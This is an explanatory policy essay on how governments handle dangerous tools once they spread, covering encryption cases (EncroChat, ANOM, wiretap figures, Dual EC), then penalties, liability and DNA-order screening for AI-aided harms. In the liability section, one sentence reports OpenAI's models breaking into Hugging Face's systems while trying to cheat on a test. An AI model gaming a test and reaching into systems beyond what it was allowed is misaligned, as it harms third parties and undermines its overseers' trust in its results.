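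## What can governments do about dangerous uses once the tool is everywhere?

Once a restriction can no longer delay a tool's spread, the government has to deal with people who already have it. Police and intelligence agencies have faced this problem with encryption since 2000. They have caught thousands of criminals who used it, usually without breaking the encryption.

To prepare for widespread encryption, a National Research Council committee recommended in 1996 that Congress consider penalties for using encrypted communications with the intent to commit a federal crime, much as mail-fraud laws punish people who use the post to commit fraud. It also urged the government to improve the technical skills of police and intelligence agencies, for example by creating a centre to help local police. The committee was almost certain that improving these skills would achieve more than promoting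 key escrow to customers who did not want it.

The advice about skill has held up better than the advice about penalties. The committee itself noted that "using" encryption is hard to define once products apply it automatically. A burglar who texts an accomplice today usually encrypts the message without thinking about it. An extra penalty would therefore apply to almost every crime that people plan by phone, and would discourage hardly anyone from encrypting.

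### Getting into the phones

Encryption protects a message while it travels, but the sender and receiver must be able to read it on their own devices, so an investigator who gets into either device can read it too. In 2016 the FBI went to court to make Apple help unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple refused, and the FBI dropped the case after someone else helped it unlock the phone.

Breaking into phones one at a time is slow, so French investigators targeted the whole network of EncroChat, which sold encrypted phones that organised criminals used widely. French law lets a judge authorise hacking in organised-crime cases, including software that records what a suspect types or sees on the screen. According to Lannier's legal history *EncroChat* (2026), a judge gave permission on 30 January 2020 and the investigators' malware began collecting data on 1 April. It gathered data from more than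 66,000 users worldwide.

By June 2023 the operation had led to 6,558 arrests, including 197 of people police considered high-value targets, according to Eurojust's *Dismantling encrypted criminal EncroChat communications leads to over 6 500 arrests* (2023). Police had seized more than 100 tonnes of cocaine and 923 weapons, and had seized or frozen nearly €900 million. Courts had handed down prison sentences totalling 7,134 years, as Riehle reports in *Results of EncroChat Take-Down*. More than 2,800 of the arrests were in Britain, according to The Record. Police would presumably have caught some of these people anyway, but few other investigations have produced so much evidence at once.

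Defendants objected that they could not check whether the messages were complete and accurate because the French government kept its method secret. France's Constitutional Council ruled in 2022 that other safeguards made up for the secrecy. The country's highest criminal court later added that investigators had captured the data from the encrypted phones in readable form and so had not decrypted anything.

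In April 2024 the European Court of Justice held that a German prosecutor could request the French data without a judge's order, but that France should have notified countries where it was collecting data and that defendants must be able to comment effectively on the evidence. The European Court of Human Rights rejected a complaint from two British defendants because they had not first used the remedies available in France. Neither court has decided whether it was proportionate to hack all of EncroChat's customers without individual suspicion. A French court approved this in January 2025, reasoning that the operation was limited to EncroChat's users. A related dispute over Sky ECC, another encrypted phone network, has reached the European Court of Justice.

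### The phone company that the FBI ran

The FBI secretly ran its own network. Distributors sold more than 12,000 ANOM phones in 100 countries, advertising them as "built by criminals for criminals". One distributor promoted ANOM by contrasting it with EncroChat and Sky ECC, which police had already taken down. Agents catalogued more than 27 million messages before ending the operation in June 2021.

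ANOM led to about 1,200 arrests and the seizure of more than 12 tons of cocaine, 300 firearms and $58 million in cash, according to *All Extradited Distributors of ANOM Hardened Encrypted Devices Plead Guilty to Racketeering* (2025), from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of California. The office also says investigators prevented more than 150 threats to life. This claim is harder to verify than a seizure, but it matters because it means police sometimes intervened before harm occurred.

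An American court refused to exclude the messages from evidence because the Fourth Amendment, which limits searches, did not apply to these defendants. That reasoning would not justify treating Americans in the United States the same way. In Australia, where police had charged 392 people, Parliament changed the law on whether courts could admit such evidence. The High Court unanimously rejected a challenge to the change, according to AAP News' *Bad news for alleged criminals nabbed in AN0M app sting*. Police in South Australia then arrested another 55 people, as Apostol (2025) reports in *55 New Arrests Made in Operation Ironside in AN0M App Sting*.

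Both operations worked because criminals had gathered on a few specialised services. Someone who plans a crime on an ordinary messaging app is hidden among many law-abiding users, and police would find it much harder to justify hacking everyone there.

### How often does encryption defeat a wiretap?

American courts publish yearly figures on wiretaps in criminal cases. The figures for 2015 come from The Intercept's *Official Tally of Wiretaps Belies Government Scare Stories About Encryption* (2016), and the later ones come from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025* and the office's 2024 report.

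| Year | Wiretaps authorised | Police met encryption | Police could not decipher it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 4,148 | 13 | At least 4 |
| 2024 | About 2,280 | 608 | 533 |
| 2025 | 1,735 | 525 | 486 |

The share of wiretaps in which police encountered encryption rose from 0.3 per cent to about 30 per cent in ten years. In 2025, police failed to decipher it in 93 per cent of the wiretaps where they encountered it. The problem is now much harder to dismiss as imaginary, as some critics did in 2015.

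Even the newer figures may understate the problem. In 2015 an FBI official, Amy Hess, said that agents often gave up on a target they expected to use an encrypted device, so those cases were never counted (The Intercept's *FBI Keeps Telling Purely Theoretical Encryption Horror Stories* (2015)). The long fall in the number of wiretaps is consistent with this but does not prove it. Much of the latest drop, for example, came from the Drug Enforcement Administration, which had cleared a backlog of cases the year before.

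Police still make arrests from wiretaps, though, and the number rose by 3 per cent in 2025, to 5,633. A wiretap that picks up some unreadable messages may also pick up ordinary calls, and it can show who contacts whom.

### Weakening everyone's encryption in secret

Intelligence agencies could also weaken encryption before anybody bought it. In September 2013, newspapers used documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, to report that the agency had secretly worked to weaken commercial products and standards. Suspicion centred on Dual EC, a random-number generator that NIST, the American standards agency, had approved in 2006.

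Programs use random numbers to make keys, so anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. The random number generator Dual EC depends on two fixed values. Whoever chose them could have kept a secret number that connects them, and could then use a little of the generator's output to predict the rest. Cryptographers pointed this out in 2007, but NIST didn't withdraw Dual EC until 2014.

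What the NSA learned this way is not public, but a 2015 case shows one of the risks. Juniper, an American maker of network equipment, discovered unauthorised code in its firewalls, which used Dual EC. Outside researchers found that somebody had replaced one of the fixed values, so the intruder could have used the same weakness to read Juniper's customers' traffic. A weakened standard exposes everyone who relies on it, including the government's own citizens, whereas hacking a phone exposes its owner and the people who write to them.

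### Britain's order to Apple

Governments have also gone back to asking companies openly for access, although Britain made its demand in secret. Apple's Advanced Data Protection keeps the keys to a user's iCloud files on the user's own devices, so Apple cannot read the files even under a court order. The British government ordered Apple to keep the ability to read them, and in February 2025 Apple responded by withdrawing the feature from British users.

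American officials objected to the order. Britain later narrowed its demand to users in the United Kingdom, and Apple challenged it again (Constantin, 2026, *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order*). On 19 November 2026, the tribunal that hears such cases confirmed that the order existed (Investigatory Powers Tribunal, 2026, *Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others*). It has not decided whether the order is lawful and will hear that question in the first half of 2027 (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*).

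All of Apple's British customers lost the feature, whether or not police had any interest in them. The government argues that online storage should be no different from a criminal's home, parcel or car, which can already be searched with a judge's authorisation, but searching one house does not weaken the neighbours' locks. A careful criminal can also encrypt files before uploading them.

### Scanning in the European Union

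The European Union's dispute is about searching private messages for images of child sexual abuse. A company can find known images by comparing each image in a message with a database. Finding new images, or adults grooming children, is harder because software has to classify the content itself.

If an app encrypts messages from one user's device to the other's, the company cannot search them on its servers. It could still search them on the phone before the app encrypts them. Supporters point out that this leaves the encryption intact. Opponents reply that users still lose the privacy that encryption was supposed to provide.

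In 2022 the European Commission proposed rules for detecting child sexual abuse material that would have covered encrypted messages. Meanwhile, temporary rules let companies search unencrypted messages voluntarily. When those rules expired on 3 April 2026, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat said they would continue anyway, according to Agence Europe's *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation, four internet giants will continue to voluntarily…*. The Union restored the temporary rules in July, until April 2028. They now exclude end-to-end encrypted messages because of amendments the Parliament adopted on 9 July, as CADE explains in *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse*.

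Negotiators have also provisionally kept encrypted messages out of the permanent rules, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). At least nine governments want companies to be free to search for known images, new images and grooming. The Parliament wants to allow searches only for known images, and only if the searches target specific users and are approved in advance.

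The explicit protection for encrypted messages in the rules on voluntary searches may not last. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) describes a leaked proposal from Ireland, which is chairing the talks, to remove it. The German bar association warns that this could allow searches on users' phones. Negotiators are due to finish on 8 December but still disagree on major points.

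Britain and the EU have had more trouble with general demands for access than France had with EncroChat. A general demand affects millions of voters and customers, who can object before police have used it to solve any cases.

### What is left for police to find

Police could adapt to encryption because most of the crimes it hides leave other traces. A cocaine dealer with a perfectly secure phone still has to ship the cocaine, store it and handle the money. Much of what police seized after hacking EncroChat was physical evidence of a trade that encryption had only partly hidden.

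AI can help commit the crime itself, so an investigation may start too late to prevent the harm. A fraudster who clones a voice still needs a bank account, which police can trace. But if an attack shuts down a hospital's computers during surgery, convicting the attacker later does not help the patients.

Police will also have fewer places to intercept communications. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home has no service provider for police to hack and does not have to send the model's answers to anyone. Investigators can still infiltrate the forums where criminals sell modified models and stolen data. They can also seize a person's computer and read its contents, though they usually need some reason to suspect that person first.

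### Penalties for AI-aided crime

Most serious misuse of AI is already illegal. American law punishes fraud by telephone or internet with up to 20 years in prison, whether the fraudster used an AI voice or an actor. Laws against hacking also apply whatever the tool. A separate offence of using AI to commit a crime would soon have the problem the National Research Council saw with encryption, because AI is becoming part of ordinary office software.

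Legislators had more reason to write new offences for sexual images, because those who wrote older laws often assumed that a camera had recorded something real. In May 2025 the United States passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic AI-made ones. Offenders face up to two years in prison, or three if the victim is a child. Since May 2026 websites have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request. Britain went further in 2025 by making it an offence to create such an image of an adult without consent, even if the creator never shares it.

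Police have made some arrests under laws on child abuse images. In February 2025, Europol announced 25 arrests and 273 identified suspects in an investigation across 19 countries. The investigation began with a Danish man who allegedly sold access to AI-made abuse images. Europol said the lack of national laws on such images had made the work harder. The investigators had a seller, a website and paying customers to follow, whereas someone who makes images at home and shows nobody leaves far less evidence.

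Convictions for AI-aided hacking are rarer. In October 2024 a Tokyo court gave a man a suspended three-year sentence for making malicious software with help from chatbots. He had little technical training, so the case is an example of AI giving a beginner new abilities, but he had not used the software to attack anyone. Courts can do very little to the state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's model for espionage in 2025 unless its members travel to a country that will arrest them.

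Fraud shows the limits of punishment most clearly. In 2024, Americans filed about 860,000 internet crime complaints with the FBI, reporting $16.6 billion in losses. These figures cover crimes with and without AI, and many victims never report. No police force can investigate each of that many cases, and police may be unable to arrest fraudsters in other countries. AI could make this worse by letting one person hold thousands of convincing conversations at once.

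Prosecutors can lose even a well-documented case. In January 2024 a political consultant, Steve Kramer, sent thousands of New Hampshire voters a recorded message that imitated President Biden's voice. The federal communications regulator fined Kramer $6 million, but a jury acquitted him of the state criminal charges. The company that carried the calls agreed to pay $1 million. Regulators may find it easier to get results from such a company, which has a licence and a business to protect, than from the person who made the recording.

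### Who else should pay?

A government can also make AI developers, or the businesses that deploy their models, pay for some of the harm. A company that expects to pay has a reason to look for dangerous flaws before its customers find them. Unlike a licence, liability does not require officials to know in advance which precautions are best.

The European Union has moved further in this direction than the United States. Its new product liability law, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, like other products. An injured person can win without proving that the maker was careless. They must still show that the product was defective and caused the injury, though courts can presume some of this in technically difficult cases. The law exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so it probably exempts a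 hobbyist who posts a modified model but not a company that makes money from one.

In the United States, courts have to apply older rules on negligence and defective products. Those rules are hard to apply to criminal misuse, because a judge may hold the criminal responsible and not the developer whose model helped. The developer is more likely to be held liable if it knew that its safeguards failed and did nothing, and less likely if the criminal could have got the same help from many other models.

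Civil liability could also matter where there is no criminal to punish. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 while trying to cheat on a test, no person had chosen Hugging Face as a target. Hacking laws generally depend on intent, but a civil court can consider whether OpenAI ran the test carefully enough.

Liability is weakest for the worst harms because the damage can exceed everything the developer owns. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion releases a model that helps somebody start an epidemic, and the epidemic causes $5 trillion of damage. The victims could collect at most 1 per cent of that, so the company has far less reason to prevent the epidemic than its cost would justify. Governments could require insurance, but no insurer could pay that much either. Liability would deter a developer even less if it had no assets within the court's reach or published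 its model anonymously.

### Checking orders for DNA

A government can also add a check at a later step that a harmful plan depends on. The best-developed example for AI's most serious risk is the screening of synthetic DNA orders.

Biologists routinely order DNA from specialised companies to study diseases, improve crops and develop drugs. The customer sends a sequence of letters, and the company builds the DNA from it. Someone who wanted to make a dangerous virus might try to order parts of its genetic material in the same way. An AI model can advise that person but cannot supply the DNA.

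A company that screens orders first checks the customer, for example by confirming that a laboratory exists and that the buyer works there. Its software also compares the ordered sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. If there is a close match, an expert decides whether the order makes sense for this customer. The company can then ask for more information, refuse the order or tell the authorities.

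The main difficulty is that a dangerous microbe shares many genes with its harmless relatives. A match may therefore mean very little, and expert review is slow and expensive. Chance matches are a smaller problem. DNA has four letters, so there are 4⁵⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible sequences of 50 letters, and two unrelated ones will almost never be identical.

Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009, have agreed to screen both orders and customers. The group has said its members account for about 80 per cent of the world's commercial capacity. That is enough to make screening routine for honest buyers and often to stop careless or impulsive ones, though a determined buyer needs only one supplier that doesn't screen.

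Most screening has been voluntary. A 2024 American framework was meant to change this by requiring federally funded scientists to buy only from companies that screened. In May 2025, before it had taken full effect, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days. The deadline passed without a replacement, which left companies unsure what standard to follow. Early in 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill that would require suppliers to screen, whoever pays for the research. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025, but the European Parliament and member states must still approve the plan.

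Tests have found serious weaknesses in suppliers' checks on orders. In 2024 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that, with the FBI's knowledge, they had ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers and received them from 36. The fragments were harmless as delivered, and some suppliers may have been less strict because the buyers belonged to a real biosecurity organisation, but checks that let through nearly all of these orders cannot offer much protection.

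AI may make screening software less effective. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported that AI design tools could alter the sequences of known toxins enough that screening programs missed many of them, though the researchers did not make any of the toxins. They warned the programs' makers before publishing, and updated programs then caught about 97 per cent of the altered toxins judged most likely to work. The makers fixed the programs quickly, but they will have to keep updating them as the design tools improve.

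The industry's structure creates other gaps. A company normally sees only its own orders, so it may miss a suspicious pattern spread across several suppliers. Laboratories can also buy machines that make DNA on the premises, which leaves the check to the machine's built-in software instead of a company with experts. Governments could require suppliers to share warnings, require checks in the machines, and regularly test both suppliers and machines with harmless decoy orders.

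Screening has a large advantage over controls on AI models because it works the same way whether the buyer got advice from a hosted model, an open-weight model or a textbook. It also affects only a few suppliers and their customers, so everybody else can use AI as before.

### Which harms are left?

Banks provide another later check. Since October 2024 British banks have had to refund most customers whom fraudsters trick into sending a bank transfer, up to £85,000 a claim. The sending and receiving banks each pay half, so both have a reason to question an unusual payment, even when the fraudster has imitated a relative's voice convincingly. In 1996 the National Research Council's committee made a related point when it called reliable ways of proving identity an important crime-fighting measure.

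How much governments can do after AI has spread depends on the harm:

| Harm | Punishment afterwards | Check at a later step | Stronger defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and impersonation | Useful if police can reach the offender | Banks can delay or refund payments | Better proof of identity |
| Sexual images | Useful, especially against people the victim knows | Websites can remove copies | Few |
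| Hacking by criminals | Weak across borders | Limited, mainly at the ransom payment | Repairs and backups |
| Hacking by states | Very weak | Hardly any | Repairs, and systems that can run offline |
| An engineered epidemic | Too late for the victims | DNA screening and laboratory controls | Early detection, clean air, vaccines |

Governments can probably contain fraud this way, although it will remain common. A bank can return stolen money, and society already tolerates some theft. Sexual images do lasting harm to the victim, and a website cannot remove copies that people have saved. But each offence affects a limited number of people, and investigators can often find the offender.

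Criminal hacking is harder to control because the police often cannot reach the hackers, and the victim may be a hospital. Good backups can limit an otherwise disastrous attack to a short disruption, so spending on defence will usually achieve more than longer prison sentences. Even good defences may not stop a foreign intelligence service, which can wait for one mistake.

Someone willing to start an engineered epidemic may not be deterred by the threat of prison. Screening DNA orders could stop many attempts if governments made it compulsory and tested it, but a state with its own laboratories would not need to order DNA. Vaccines and cleaner indoor air would reduce the damage from any epidemic, natural or deliberate, but they take years to put in place, while open-weight models have recently been months behind closed ones.
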